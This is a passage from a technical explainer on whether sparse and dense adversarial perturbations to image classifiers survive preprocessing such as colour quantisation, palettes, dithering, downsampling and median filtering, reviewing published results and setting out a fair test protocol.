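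The table applies this to a 224 × 224 greyscale image in which every pixel changes by ε.

| Bits | Pixels that jump, ε = 8/255 | L2 norm (7.03 before) | Pixels that jump, ε = 1/255 | L2 norm (0.88 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97% | 7.1 | 12% | 2.5 |
| 4 | 47% | 10.2 | 6% | 3.6 |
| 3 | 22% | 15.0 | 3% | 5.3 |

The L2 norm grows because the same total change is concentrated in fewer pixels. At 4 bits, a perturbation of one level per pixel becomes a change of 17 levels in each of about 2,950 pixels. Quantisation therefore makes a dense perturbation sparser, and for ε = 8/255 it cuts the effective support from 50,176 to about 23,600 pixels.

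A change smaller than one step can survive quantisation, contrary to a common claim. The mistake can come from quantising the perturbation by itself. At 4 bits, for example, 8/255 is 0.47 steps, which rounds to zero. But the software quantises images, and Q(x + δ) − Q(x) is not the same as Q(δ), so one has to process both images and then subtract, as with the median filter. Xu and colleagues give an extreme example, an image that looks uniformly grey but contains values of 0.49 and 0.51. At 1 bit it can turn into any black-and-white picture, because differences of 0.02 become differences of 1.

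Quantisation noise hardly matters to a model that computes a weighted sum. If all 50,176 weights have the same magnitude and the pixels jump independently, a one-level perturbation still shifts the sum by its original amount on average after quantisation to 4 bits, and this average shift is 56 times the standard deviation.

Neighbouring pixels in real photographs often have nearly equal values, so they don't jump between quantisation levels independently. Suppose a flat patch has a value of 120 on the 0 to 255 scale. At 4 bits the nearest level is 119, and values above 127.5 go to 136. If the attacker changes each pixel by +8 or −8 at random, the raised pixels go to 136 while the lowered ones stay at 119. The patch brightens by 8.5 levels on average, although the perturbation averaged zero. In a patch that starts at exactly 119, the same perturbation disappears. The average change after quantisation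 matches the average perturbation only over many areas of differing brightness.

Downsampling the image first can also make an isolated change smaller than a step. Area averaging with k = 4 reduces a change of 0.9 to 0.056, which is 0.84 of a step at 4 bits, so it has an 84% chance of shifting the pixel by a whole level. At k = 18, the factor for the phone photograph, the chance is about 4%.

### When small changes do disappear

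The derivation assumes that the original values are spread evenly between the levels. If they lie exactly on the levels, every change smaller than half a step disappears, and every change between half a step and a full step is rounded up to a full step.

Handwritten digits from MNIST come close to this at 1 bit. Most pixels are almost black or almost white, and the cutoff is 0.5. Adding 0.3 to a black pixel gives 0.3, which rounds back to black. A change of that size can only move pixels between 0.2 and 0.8 across the cutoff, and these are mostly grey ones along the edges of the strokes. The FGSM and BIM attacks that Xu and colleagues ran on MNIST changed pixels by at most 0.302, so 1-bit rounding removes most of the perturbation. The Carlini-Wagner L0 attack changed pixels by up to 0.996, and rounding leaves such changes in place.

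Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, describe the difference in terms of how pixel values cluster. If a dataset's values form a few well-separated groups, one level per group is enough, and a small change can't move a value from one group to another. Photographs have no such gaps, so keeping the classifier accurate requires many closely spaced levels. Many values then lie near the midpoint between two levels, where a small change can push them from one level to the other.

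### Rounding error in the clean image

Quantisation also changes the unaltered image. If the values are spread evenly between the levels, the root-mean-square error is s/√12. At 4 bits that is 0.019, or about 5 of the original levels. Over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image, the error has an L2 norm of about 7.5, while the Carlini-Wagner L2 perturbations that Xu and colleagues measured on such images averaged 0.666. The quantisation error is about eleven times as large as these successful attacks, but it usually doesn't change the model's label because its direction was not chosen to mislead the model.

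Near the decision boundary, however, even an undirected error can change the label. In the earlier four-pixel model, the weights add up to 8. Rounding to 4 bits moves each pixel by up to 0.033, and so the weighted sum by up to 0.27. If an attack lowers the sum by exactly the 0.8 needed to change the label, rounding is as likely to undo it as to push it further. This is true of both the attack that darkens one pixel by 0.2 and the one that darkens all four by 0.1. An attack that lowers the sum by 1.07 always survives. If a clean image starts only 0.2 from the boundary, rounding alone may change its label.

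Random errors would mostly cancel across thousands of pixels. The image would typically move by only s/√12 along any one direction, such as the shortest route to the decision boundary, regardless of the number of pixels. At 4 bits, that is less than 3% of the average DeepFool perturbation (L2 norm 0.726). An attack with an overshoot of a few per cent should therefore nearly always survive, but published tests at 4 bits found many more failures.

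One likely reason is that rounding error depends on local brightness, so neighbouring pixels tend to have similar errors. *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) points this out and argues that it makes rounding error more like an adversarial perturbation than random noise is. For instance, coarse rounding turns a gradually brightening sky into bands with false edges between them. The estimate also doesn't account for the curvature of decision boundaries.

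### Rounding an attack to 8 bits

Even rounding to steps as small as 1/255 can undo an attack computed in floating point. The original image came from an 8-bit file, so every value starts exactly on a level, and rounding returns slightly changed values to their original levels.

In *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020) worked out how rounding affects a perturbation. If FGSM changes every value by less than half a level, rounding restores the original image exactly, but if the changes are between half a level and a whole one, rounding enlarges each to a whole level. For a perturbation in a random direction, where the changes vary in size, they calculated that rounding shortens the perturbation to a 299 × 299 colour image when its root-mean-square size is below about 0.28 levels. They also checked 25 papers on adversarial examples from major computer-vision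 conferences in 2019, and found that 88% proposed attacks whose outputs were not valid digital images.

In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) measured how rounding affects attacks from 20 published tools at their default settings. Most of the ImageNet tests used 100 photographs, each from a different class. Rounding cut the success rate of the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack from 100% to 10%, and that of DeepFool from 100% to 23%. The dense BIM attack stayed at 100% because it changes pixel values in whole levels, and the sparse JSMA attack stayed at 96%. The tools attacked different models and only some aimed at a specific label, so the figures can't be used to rank the attacks, but the BIM result shows that being dense doesn't by itself make an attack fragile.

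The 10% figure and the slight weakening that Carlini and Wagner described can both be right if rounding usually leaves the image just over the decision boundary, on the side where the attack fails. Carlini and Wagner counted successes after their value-by-value repair, which never failed in their tests. Bu and colleagues used the conversion supplied with the tool, apparently without the repair.

Bonnet and colleagues make a similar repair in a single pass. They round each value to the whole level just above or just below it. Choosing the level closer to the original keeps the perturbation faint, but restores the original image if every change is smaller than one level. Choosing the level that most favours the wrong label, according to the gradient, preserves the attack but makes larger changes. Their method ranks the values by how much each helps the attack relative to the change it adds,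 then uses a binary search to find the smallest set that must be rounded in the attack's favour to keep the image misclassified. In their ImageNet tests, the search needed at most 18 runs of the model. Against the ResNet-18 network, FGSM with this guided rounding did about as well as FGSM without any rounding.

One of their examples shows that the size of a perturbation doesn't determine whether the attack survives rounding. Ordinary rounding left a perturbation of 0.23 levels in an attacked photograph of a street sign, and ResNet-50 still recognised the sign. Guided rounding left 0.32 levels, and the network labelled the picture a doormat. They repeated this on a version of the network trained to resist attacks, which took a much larger perturbation to fool. Ordinary rounding left 7.16 levels, about thirty times as much as on the first network, yet the network again recognised the street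 sign. Guided rounding left only 6.91 levels, and the network labelled the picture a doormat. The attack on the second network had presumably stopped so close to the decision boundary that ordinary rounding, which shifts each value by at most half a level, was enough to undo it.

An attacker can also round during the search, so that later steps correct the damage. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Walking on the Edge*, tried this with their own attack on Inception v3. Every version fooled the network on essentially all images, but the average L2 norm differed:

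| When the attack rounds | Average L2 norm after 100 iterations |
|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 1.43 |
| After every iteration | 0.32 |
| After every iteration, with step lengths adjusted for rounding | 0.28 |
| Never (not a valid 8-bit image) | 0.16 |

Later work also suggests that the 8-bit limit is a small obstacle for an attacker who accounts for it. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2020) chooses from more than two levels when rounding and favours changes that are hard to detect. *Generating Adversarial Images in Quantized Domains* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2022) extends guided rounding to JPEG files and reports no extra distortion.

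The result also depends on how pixel values are converted to integers. *DMS* (2024), another paper on preserving attacks in saved files, lists both ordinary rounding and truncation, which drops everything after the decimal point. Under truncation, a pixel at level 100 that the attacker raises by 0.9 goes back to 100, while one lowered by 0.1 drops to 99. A faint random-sign perturbation therefore becomes a pattern of darker pixels only.

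### Palettes

Evenly spaced levels can fit an image poorly. Chen and colleagues imagine single-pixel images with values near 0.6 in one class and near 1 in the other. Rounding to 1 bit turns both into 1, so no classifier could separate them. Choosing a palette to fit the data avoids this. For a GIF, for example, software can select up to 256 colours for each image, and it usually replaces each pixel's colour with the closest of these.

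With a palette, the step is the distance between neighbouring colours, which varies across the colour range. A good palette has its colours where pixel values are common, so many values lie close to a palette colour and far from the midpoint between two. The jump probability then overestimates how often small changes survive.

It also matters whether the software chooses the palette before or after the attack. Chen and colleagues fit theirs to the training data, so an altered image can't affect it. A palette fitted to the altered image can shift along with the perturbation. Suppose a picture has three flat areas with values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the software allows three greys. A palette fixed at those values would erase any change of 0.03. If the software instead fits the palette to the altered image, and the attacker brightens every pixel by 0.03, the palette becomes 0.23, 0.53 and 0.93,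 and the whole perturbation survives. If the changes are +0.03 and −0.03 at random, each area still averages its original value, so the palette stays the same and the perturbation disappears.

A palette can greatly shrink sparse changes, even though evenly spaced levels leave them nearly intact. Suppose the attacker turns one mid-grey pixel in a black-and-white photograph pure red. If the palette contains only greys, the closest one to red has a value of about 0.33, and the L2 norm of the change falls from 0.87 to 0.29. A palette made of the most frequent colours would leave out red even if the attacker changed a hundred pixels this way. A palette chosen to minimise the total squared error might include it, because large changes add a lot to the error.

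*Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017) adapts to the image more simply. It keeps the intervals equal and chooses two, four or six of them based on the image's entropy, a measure of how varied its pixel values are. A dense perturbation can raise the entropy, so an altered image may get more intervals than the original.

### Dithering

Dithering varies the rounding from pixel to pixel so that areas keep roughly their original average brightness. The simplest kind adds random noise of up to half the gap between levels in either direction before rounding. A value 30% of the way from one level to the next then rounds up 30% of the time, so its expected output equals the original value.

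With this kind of dithering, the probability of a jump is |δ|/s for every value, even one exactly on a level, provided the software adds the same noise to both images. At 1 bit, an attacker who raises a black MNIST pixel by 0.3 has a 30% chance of turning it white, whereas ordinary rounding would always return it to black. The drawback is that dithering doubles the average squared rounding error. *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* also adds noise before quantising, to soften the abrupt jumps at the edges of each interval.

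Error diffusion, another common kind of dithering, rounds one pixel at a time and passes each rounding error to neighbours that it hasn't processed yet. At 1 bit, a flat grey patch of value 0.30 becomes a pattern in which about 30% of the pixels are white. If the attacker brightens the patch by 8/255, the share rises to about 33%. Ordinary rounding would make the patch black in both cases. If the software later shrinks the dithered image by area averaging, the patch becomes grey again and most of the brightening returns.

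Error diffusion does little to preserve a random-sign perturbation, because the perturbation's local average is close to zero. A large isolated change survives at its own position, but it also changes the rounding error passed to later pixels, which can alter how the software rounds many of them. The quantised versions of the original and perturbed images may therefore differ at far more pixels than the attacker changed.

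## Set up a test that compares the two kinds fairly

A test can show how the layout of a perturbation affects its survival only if the sparse and dense attacks are otherwise as alike as possible. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the model and the exact resizing code. Write down the library and its version, the filter, whether anti-aliasing is on, how the code rounds, and every image size.
2. Choose at least one sparse and one dense attack that stop searching under the same rule.
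3. Attack images that the model classifies correctly, save the results as 8-bit files and load them again. Keep the images on which each attack still succeeds, and note which ones the attacks have in common.
4. Vary the downsampling factor k at the full 8 bits, then the bit depth b at full size, then both together.
5. At every setting, report the survival rate, the recovered accuracy and the clean accuracy, with the number of images behind each.

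Small differences in the resizing code can determine the result. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) reports that enlarging images from 330 to 331 pixels was enough to stop attacks from working on systems they weren't computed for. When both k and b change, the order of downsampling and quantisation also matters. Quantising to 4 bits leaves at most 16 levels, but averaging 2 × 2 blocks afterwards can increase that to 61. The setting k = 1, b = 8 changes nothing, so if any attack kept in step 3 fails there, the code has a fault.

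Step 3 is to measure the perturbation in the saved file rather than rely on the attack's settings. In *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026) ran FGSM on several classifiers at the same nominal ε. At ε = 0.1, they report peak signal-to-noise ratios of 20.19 decibels for ResNet50 and 26.28 for MobileNetV2. Those ratios correspond to typical changes of 0.098 and 0.049, so the perturbation was twice as large for ResNet50, presumably because the code scaled pixel values differently for the two models.

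The three rates in step 5 don't all have the same denominator. Suppose an attack succeeds on 100 images, and after preprocessing the model still labels 90 of the unaltered originals correctly. Clean accuracy is then 90%. The survival rate counts only the altered copies of those 90 images, because preprocessing alone causes an error on the other ten. If the model still mislabels 45 of these copies after preprocessing, the survival rate is 45/90, or 50%. Recovered accuracy counts all 100 altered copies. If the model labels 2 of the other ten correctly, recovered accuracy is (45 + 2)/100, or 47%.

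Clean accuracy can change how the other two measures should be interpreted. Mukta and colleagues found that, for a third model, EfficientNetB0, 4-bit colour restored the correct label for only 0.2% of the attacked images. But the same setting also made the model mislabel 43% of the unaltered images, all of which it had classified correctly before.

### Overshoot

A linear classifier shows how a comparison can mislead when one attack goes further past the decision boundary than the other. Let g be the score of the correct label minus the highest other score, so that the model is right when g is positive. Call its value for the original image the clean margin. An attack that moves g by (1 + κ) times the clean margin ends up κ margins past the boundary, and κ is its overshoot. If preprocessing keeps a fraction r of that movement and doesn't change the clean margin, then

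g after preprocessing = clean margin × (1 − r(1 + κ))

The attack survives only if r(1 + κ) exceeds 1. With κ = 0.1, r must be above 0.91, so losing a tenth of the movement is enough to undo the attack. With κ = 3, r need only be above 0.25.

Suppose that moving every pixel by 2/255 in the harmful direction just reaches the boundary. One attacker moves each pixel by 2.2/255 (κ = 0.1), and another uses the same signs at 8/255 (κ = 3). Apart from rounding, the two perturbations have the same L0, effective support and smoothness. If preprocessing halves both perturbations, the first covers 0.55 of the margin and fails, while the second covers twice the margin and survives.

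A sparse attack with κ = 3 and r = 0.3 survives because (1 + κ)r is 1.2, while a dense attack with κ = 0.1 and r = 0.9 fails because the product is 0.99. Someone who looked only at survival would conclude that the preprocessing favours sparse perturbations, even though it removed 70% of the sparse attack's effect and only 10% of the dense one's.

We can measure the same quantities in a real network. Write x for the original, x′ for the altered image and T for the preprocessing:

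- κ = −g(x′) / g(x)
- r = (g(T(x)) − g(T(x′))) / (g(x) − g(x′))
- q = g(T(x)) / g(x), the share of the clean margin that remains

The survival condition becomes r(1 + κ) > q. It follows from the definitions, so it holds for any network, although r may now depend on how far the attack went. Reporting the median κ and r for each attack shows whether it survived because preprocessing did little to weaken it or because it started with a large margin.

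### Attacks that stop early and attacks that use their whole budget

Overshoot depends largely on what the attack optimises. *AttackBench* (2024) distinguishes fixed-budget attacks, which maximise confidence in a wrong label within a size limit, from minimum-norm attacks, which look for the closest adversarial example. *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack* (2019) calls minimum-norm attacks "zero-confidence" because their results usually lie on the decision boundary. A minimum-norm attack can therefore fail where a fixed-budget attack of the same density survives.

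Both groups include sparse and dense attacks, so a tester can compare like with like:

| | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm | Carlini-Wagner L0 | Carlini-Wagner L2 |
| Fixed-budget | Sparse-PGD | PGD |

You can't always tell from an attack's name which rule it followed, though. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, stopped PGD at the first misclassification because they wanted the smallest sufficient distortion. That makes a fixed-budget attack behave like a minimum-norm one. Conversely, Carlini and Wagner's attacks have a confidence parameter, and raising it pushes the result further past the boundary. They also call it κ, but define it as an absolute gap between scores, so the same setting can mean a large overshoot on one image and a small one on another.

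Raising an attack's confidence margin usually helps it work outside the conditions it was computed for, but not always. *Increased-confidence adversarial examples for deep learning counter-forensics* (2020) attacked networks that detect image editing. In one case, a higher margin raised the transfer rate from 60% to more than 90% when the target network had been trained on different data. For one pair of networks that detect resizing, however, a higher margin made transfer less likely.

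### The destruction rate

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used an early measure of survival, the "destruction rate", in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. They printed adversarial images, photographed them with a phone, cropped the photos and classified them with Inception v3. The destruction rate is the share of images that the model classifies correctly again after the transformation, counting only those it classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. This is the same as recovered accuracy in step 5. Subtracting it from 100% overstates survival whenever the transformation also makes the model misclassify clean images.

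The table shows their results at ε = 16/255. The last row shows an iterative attack that targets the label the model ranks least likely. The second column includes only images that the model misclassified with at least 80% confidence before printing.

| Attack | Destroyed, random images | Destroyed, confident errors only |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| BIM | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Least-likely class | 72.2% | 87.5% |

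FGSM, which takes a single step, survived best. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks find subtler perturbations, which depend on exact combinations of pixel values that photographing the image disturbs. Selecting for confidence helped FGSM but seems to have hurt the other two attacks. For those two, a larger κ apparently came with a smaller r, so overshoot alone doesn't predict survival.

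The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. The perturbations also differed in size, since the iterative attacks didn't always use the full ε. The ranking doesn't hold in general either, because when Xu and colleagues reduced images to 4 bits, BIM survived about as well as FGSM.

Kurakin and colleagues also simulated simpler transformations on 1,000 images. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of FGSM and BIM attacks, whereas blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80% or 90% of iterative attacks. The survival condition may explain the contrast result. Lower contrast shrinks both the attack's movement and the clean margin, so r and q fall by similar amounts.

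*NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) later applied the measure to photographs taken from different distances. Changing the distance changes the pattern of pixels an object produces, and the paper reported that this severely disrupted most attacks. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) applied the measure to rotation, noise, blur and JPEG compression. Attacks built to withstand random noise also survived the other transformations better, so robustness to one kind of preprocessing can carry over to another.

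The "defence success rate" of Mukta and colleagues appears to be the same measure. Their formula divides by all 500 images, but their reported percentages for ResNet50 fit a denominator of 471, the number of images on which the attack had succeeded at that strength.

### Ways of matching attacks across norms

An L0 limit of 100 pixels and an L-infinity limit of 8/255 have no common unit, so the tester has to match the attacks on some other measure.

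One option is to match the two kinds of perturbation on confidence. Xu and colleagues tuned their attacks to produce high-confidence errors, but average confidence on ImageNet ranged from 64% for FGSM to 99.7% for BIM. Probabilities also compress differences near the top of the scale. With two labels, 99% confidence corresponds to a score gap of 4.6 and 99.99% to 9.2. Matching g as a multiple of the clean margin avoids this, but it doesn't control the size or visibility of the perturbation.

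Duhme and colleagues instead matched initial success by choosing, for each norm, the strength at which accuracy fell to a third of its clean value. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) points out that with a minimum-norm attack, you can set the limit afterwards and count only successes below it. But two attacks that each fool the model on two thirds of the images can have very different overshoots and succeed on different images.

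Matching the two kinds of perturbation by visibility suits a test of what an attacker can get past a human viewer. Duhme and colleagues object that researchers often choose attack strength arbitrarily and justify it by looking at the results. Shirian and colleagues used LPIPS and DISTS, two learned measures of how different a pair of images looks, but caution that a lower value doesn't prove that people can't see the change. Matching by visibility also doesn't control for initial success or overshoot.

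Shirian and colleagues also matched attacks in a way that isolates layout particularly well. They ran an attack with a cap on the change to each value, recorded the L1 norm of each successful result, and reran the attack on the same image with that norm as its budget and no cap. On ImageNet, the uncapped versions had a median effective support of 215 values and a median peak of 0.457, compared with 1,770 and 0.016 for the capped ones. L2 norm and overshoot could still differ between the two versions, so a tester should record both.

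The cap on perturbation size must apply during the search. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 92% of the time when the search enforced a cap of 16/255, but only 47% of the time when the perturbations were clipped to 16/255 after the search.

Equal overshoot is the best main comparison for a question about preprocessing, because overshoot appears directly in the survival condition. The norms and a visibility measure can be reported alongside it.

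### What counts as survival

A targeted attack has three possible outcomes after preprocessing. Suppose 30 of 100 images still get the attacker's label, 50 get the correct one and 20 get some third label. The attack then survives on 30% of the images by the targeted criterion and on 50% by the untargeted one, which counts any wrong label. A defender could report that preprocessing removed the target label in 70% of cases or restored the correct label in 50%. Kurakin and colleagues counted only restored labels, even for their least-likely-class attack.

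The gap between untargeted and targeted success can be large. *MissClick* (2026) attacked models that locate where to click on a screenshot. Under either JPEG compression or blur, untargeted success against the OS-Atlas model fell from 75% to below 21%, while targeted success fell below 5%. Xu and colleagues' sparse attacks were all targeted, whereas the dense attacks FGSM, BIM and DeepFool were not. A fair test should therefore use the same success criterion and attack goal for both kinds.

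Heavy downsampling also complicates the definition of an adversarial example. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues distinguish three definitions: the model's prediction differs from its original one, from the true label of the original image, or from the true label of the altered image. These nearly coincide when the perturbation is small and the model is accurate. But a photograph of a dog shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels may have no clear true label, in which case the third definition can't be applied.

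### Where the resizing happens

Resizing images down and back up lets the tester keep the same model, but gives it blurred images unlike those it was trained on. A model trained at low resolution is closer to a real system with a small input, but an attack may fail there because it doesn't transfer to a different model.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained and attacked separate models at 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels. The mean squared change needed to fool the models on 90% of images generally fell as resolution rose. An attack just strong enough at 400 pixels may therefore be too weak for the 64-pixel model, even if downsampling removes none of it. Attacking the 64-pixel model directly gives a baseline. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) instead retrains networks on transformed images.

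A fair test must also specify whether the attacker alters the image before or after the system's own resize. Xu and colleagues altered the 224 × 224 input itself, but a real attacker may control only the uploaded file. For the 4,000-pixel phone photograph (k = 18), a perturbation of 100 input pixels would cover about 32,000 pixels of the file. An attack computed on the file through the resizing code already accounts for that resize, so it is partly adaptive.

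### How much 100 images can tell

If 60 of 100 attacks survive, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for the survival rate is 50% to 69%. If none survive, the true rate could still be as high as 3.7%. A margin of 3 percentage points either way requires about 1,070 images when the rate is near 50%. Survival rates are often calculated from fewer images than the full sample. Kurakin and colleagues used 102 images per photo experiment, but calculated their rates for random images from only about 50 to 80 of them.

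Suppose a sparse attack survives on 60 of 100 images and a dense one on 50 of a different 100. The difference is 10 points, with a margin of error of about 14, so it could easily be due to chance. Testing both attacks on the same 100 images can shrink that margin. If both survive on 45 images, only the sparse one on 15 and only the dense one on 5, the difference is still 10 points, but the margin is about 8.5. This is the reason to record the common images in step 3. Shirian and colleagues also compare attacks on paired images, and they report Wilson intervals.

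### A results table to fill in

Each pair of attacks gets its own copy of the table. The notes above it give the model, resizing code, order of operations, stopping rule, success criterion, and each attack's norms and median κ. The value n is the number of images common to both attacks whose unaltered versions the model still classifies correctly at that setting. Each survival rate appears with its interval, and targeted attacks have an extra column for the share that keeps the target label.

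| k | b | Clean accuracy | n | Sparse: survival | Sparse: recovered | Sparse: median r | Dense: survival | Dense: recovered | Dense: median r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | | | | | | | | |
| 2 | 8 | | | | | | | | |
| 4 | 8 | | | | | | | | |
| 1 | 5 | | | | | | | | |
| 1 | 4 | | | | | | | | |
| 1 | 3 | | | | | | | | |
| 2 | 5 | | | | | | | | |
| 2 | 4 | | | | | | | | |
| 4 | 4 | | | | | | | | |

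## What tests of unadapted attacks found

An attack is unadapted if the attacker computed it without knowing about the preprocessing. The main side-by-side comparison of unadapted sparse and dense attacks is the feature-squeezing study that Xu and colleagues published in 2017. Its models are outdated (the ImageNet classifier labelled only about 69% of ordinary photographs correctly), but it put every attack through the same filters, so its results cover part of the table at the end of the previous section.

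### The feature-squeezing experiments

For each of three datasets, Xu and colleagues took the first 100 test images that their model classified correctly and ran up to eleven attacks on them. FGSM, BIM and DeepFool were untargeted. JSMA and the three Carlini-Wagner attacks ran twice each, once targeting the next label in the list and once targeting the label to which the model gave the lowest probability. They left out DeepFool on MNIST because it made the digits unrecognisable, and JSMA on ImageNet because the computer ran out of memory.

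The team saved every result at 8 bits per channel. They then reduced the bit depth or smoothed the image, and counted how many of the 100 images the model labelled correctly. This count is close to recovered accuracy, but it also includes images on which the attack had failed from the start. FGSM, for example, had failed on 15 of the CIFAR-10 images, so the model's accuracy was already 15% before any bit-depth reduction or smoothing.

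The next table shows the CIFAR-10 attacks. In cells with two figures, the first is for the next label and the second is for the least likely label.

| Attack | Pixels changed | L2 | L-infinity | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.7% | 0.863 | 0.016 | 85% |
| BIM | 99.3% | 0.368 | 0.008 | 95% |
| Carlini-Wagner L-infinity | 99.0 / 99.5% | 0.446 / 0.527 | 0.012 / 0.014 | 98 / 98% |
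| DeepFool | 99.5% | 0.235 | 0.028 | 73% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 76.8 / 85.5% | 0.288 / 0.358 | 0.034 / 0.042 | 98 / 97% |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 1.9 / 2.4% | 2.103 / 2.530 | 0.650 / 0.712 | 98 / 98% |
| JSMA | 7.9 / 9.8% | 4.954 / 5.488 | 0.896 / 0.904 | 43 / 40% |

On a 32 × 32 image, 1.9% is about 19 pixels. The table below gives the percentage of these images that the model labelled correctly after each filter.

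| Attack | No filter | 5 bits | 4 bits | 2 × 2 median | Non-local smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 15 | 17 | 21 | 38 | 27 |
| BIM | 8 | 13 | 29 | 56 | 46 |
| Carlini-Wagner L-infinity | 0 / 0 | 12 / 19 | 69 / 74 | 84 / 86 | 80 / 84 |
| DeepFool | 2 | 40 | 72 | 83 | 76 |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 0 / 0 | 40 / 47 | 84 / 84 | 87 / 83 | 84 / 88 |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 7 / 10 | 88 / 85 | 11 / 11 |
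| JSMA | 0 / 0 | 21 / 17 | 23 / 20 | 84 / 76 | 44 / 32 |
| Unaltered test images | 94.8 | 94.6 | 93.1 | 89.3 | 91.2 |

On CIFAR-10, reducing the images to 4 bits restored 84% of those altered by the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, but only 7% to 10% of those altered by the L0 attack. Smoothing with the median filter restored similar shares of both, 83% to 87% for L2 and 85% to 88% for L0. With 100 images per attack, differences of a few points could be chance. Results like these are often summarised as showing that sparse perturbations survive quantisation and dense ones survive smoothing, but the CIFAR-10 results fit only the first half of that summary.

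The median filter's 88% recovery is close to the maximum possible. The filter lowers accuracy on the whole test set from 94.8% to 89.3%, so at most about 94% of the images that the model had labelled correctly can still be correct after filtering.

Only FGSM and BIM kept much of their effect after smoothing. They also survived colour quantisation to 4 bits better than the other dense attacks, so density alone does not predict how well an attack survives.

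Whether smoothing removes a sparse perturbation depends on the filter. Unlike a median filter, non-local smoothing searches a larger area for patches that resemble each small patch, and averages them. It restored the L2 images about as well as the median filter did, but only 11% of the L0 images. This is probably because a patch containing a bright dot has few close matches elsewhere in the picture to average it with.

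### Handwritten digits

MNIST images fit the first half of the rule almost perfectly. Xu and colleagues reduced them to 1 bit.

| Attack | L-infinity | No filter | 1 bit | 2 × 2 median | 3 × 3 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.302 | 54 | 92 | 61 | 59 |
| BIM | 0.302 | 9 | 87 | 16 | 14 |
| Carlini-Wagner L-infinity | 0.251 / 0.278 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 70 / 55 | 43 / 46 |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 0.656 / 0.734 | 0 / 0 | 83 / 66 | 51 / 35 | 51 / 53 |
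| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 0.996 / 0.996 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 39 / 36 | 67 / 59 |
| JSMA | 1.000 / 1.000 | 27 / 40 | 50 / 49 | 62 / 56 | 82 / 79 |

The share of adversarial images restored at 1 bit falls as the largest change to a pixel grows, from 100% for the L-infinity attack to zero for the L0 attack. The L2 attack lies between them because only some of its changes are large enough to move a pixel across the 0.5 cutoff. In a larger test on all 10,000 MNIST test images, the model with the 1-bit filter labelled 87.6% correctly after a PGD attack with a limit of 0.4. A model trained to resist PGD attacks but used without the filter labelled 14.8% correctly.

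The median filters did worse on digits than on photographs. The 2 × 2 window restored only 36% to 39% of the L0 images. Two white pixels are enough to make this window's output white, so a changed pixel next to a stroke can survive. The 3 × 3 window needs five white pixels, and it restored more images. This explanation is an inference from how the filter works, since the published accuracy figures don't include the positions of the changed pixels.

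### The rule fails on ImageNet

Each photograph had 224 × 224 pixels, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. The sparse Carlini-Wagner L0 attack changed 0.3% of these pixels when targeting the next label and 0.5% when targeting the least likely label.

| Attack | L2 | Mean confidence | No filter | 5 bits | 4 bits | 2 × 2 median | 3 × 3 median | Non-local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 3.009 | 64% | 1 | 2 | 5 | 22 | 33 | 10 |
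| BIM | 1.406 | 99.7% | 0 | 0 | 4 | 28 | 41 | 25 |
| Carlini-Wagner L-infinity | 1.312 / 1.909 | 90 / 81% | 0 / 0 | 33 / 60 | 66 / 79 | 75 / 81 | 73 / 76 | 77 / 82 |
| DeepFool | 0.726 | 80% | 11 | 21 | 44 | 72 | 66 | 57 |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 0.666 / 1.027 | 76 / 76% | 10 / 3 | 68 / 66 | 84 / 82 | 81 / 84 | 77 / 79 | 87 / 86 |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 6.825 / 9.082 | 92 / 81% | 0 / 0 | 7 / 18 | 38 / 67 | 85 / 85 | 81 / 79 | 43 / 47 |
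| Unaltered images | – | – | 69.7 | 69.4 | 68.0 | 65.4 | 62.1 | 65.4 |

Quantising to 4 bits restored the correct label for 38% to 67% of the images from the sparse L0 attack, but for only 4% of those from BIM and 5% of those from FGSM, which are both dense attacks. The dense perturbations survived far better even though BIM changed each value by at most about 1/255, a small fraction of a 4-bit step.

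The median filter still removed the L0 perturbations well. It left most of the FGSM and BIM images misclassified but restored most of the images from the other dense attacks. Comparing only BIM with the L0 attack would therefore suggest that dense perturbations survive smoothing, but comparing only the Carlini-Wagner L2 and L0 attacks would show hardly any difference between dense and sparse perturbations.

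### Possible explanations for the ImageNet results

The explanations that follow are interpretations. Xu and colleagues published accuracies and average distortions, but testing the explanations properly would require the model's score for the correct label before and after each filter.

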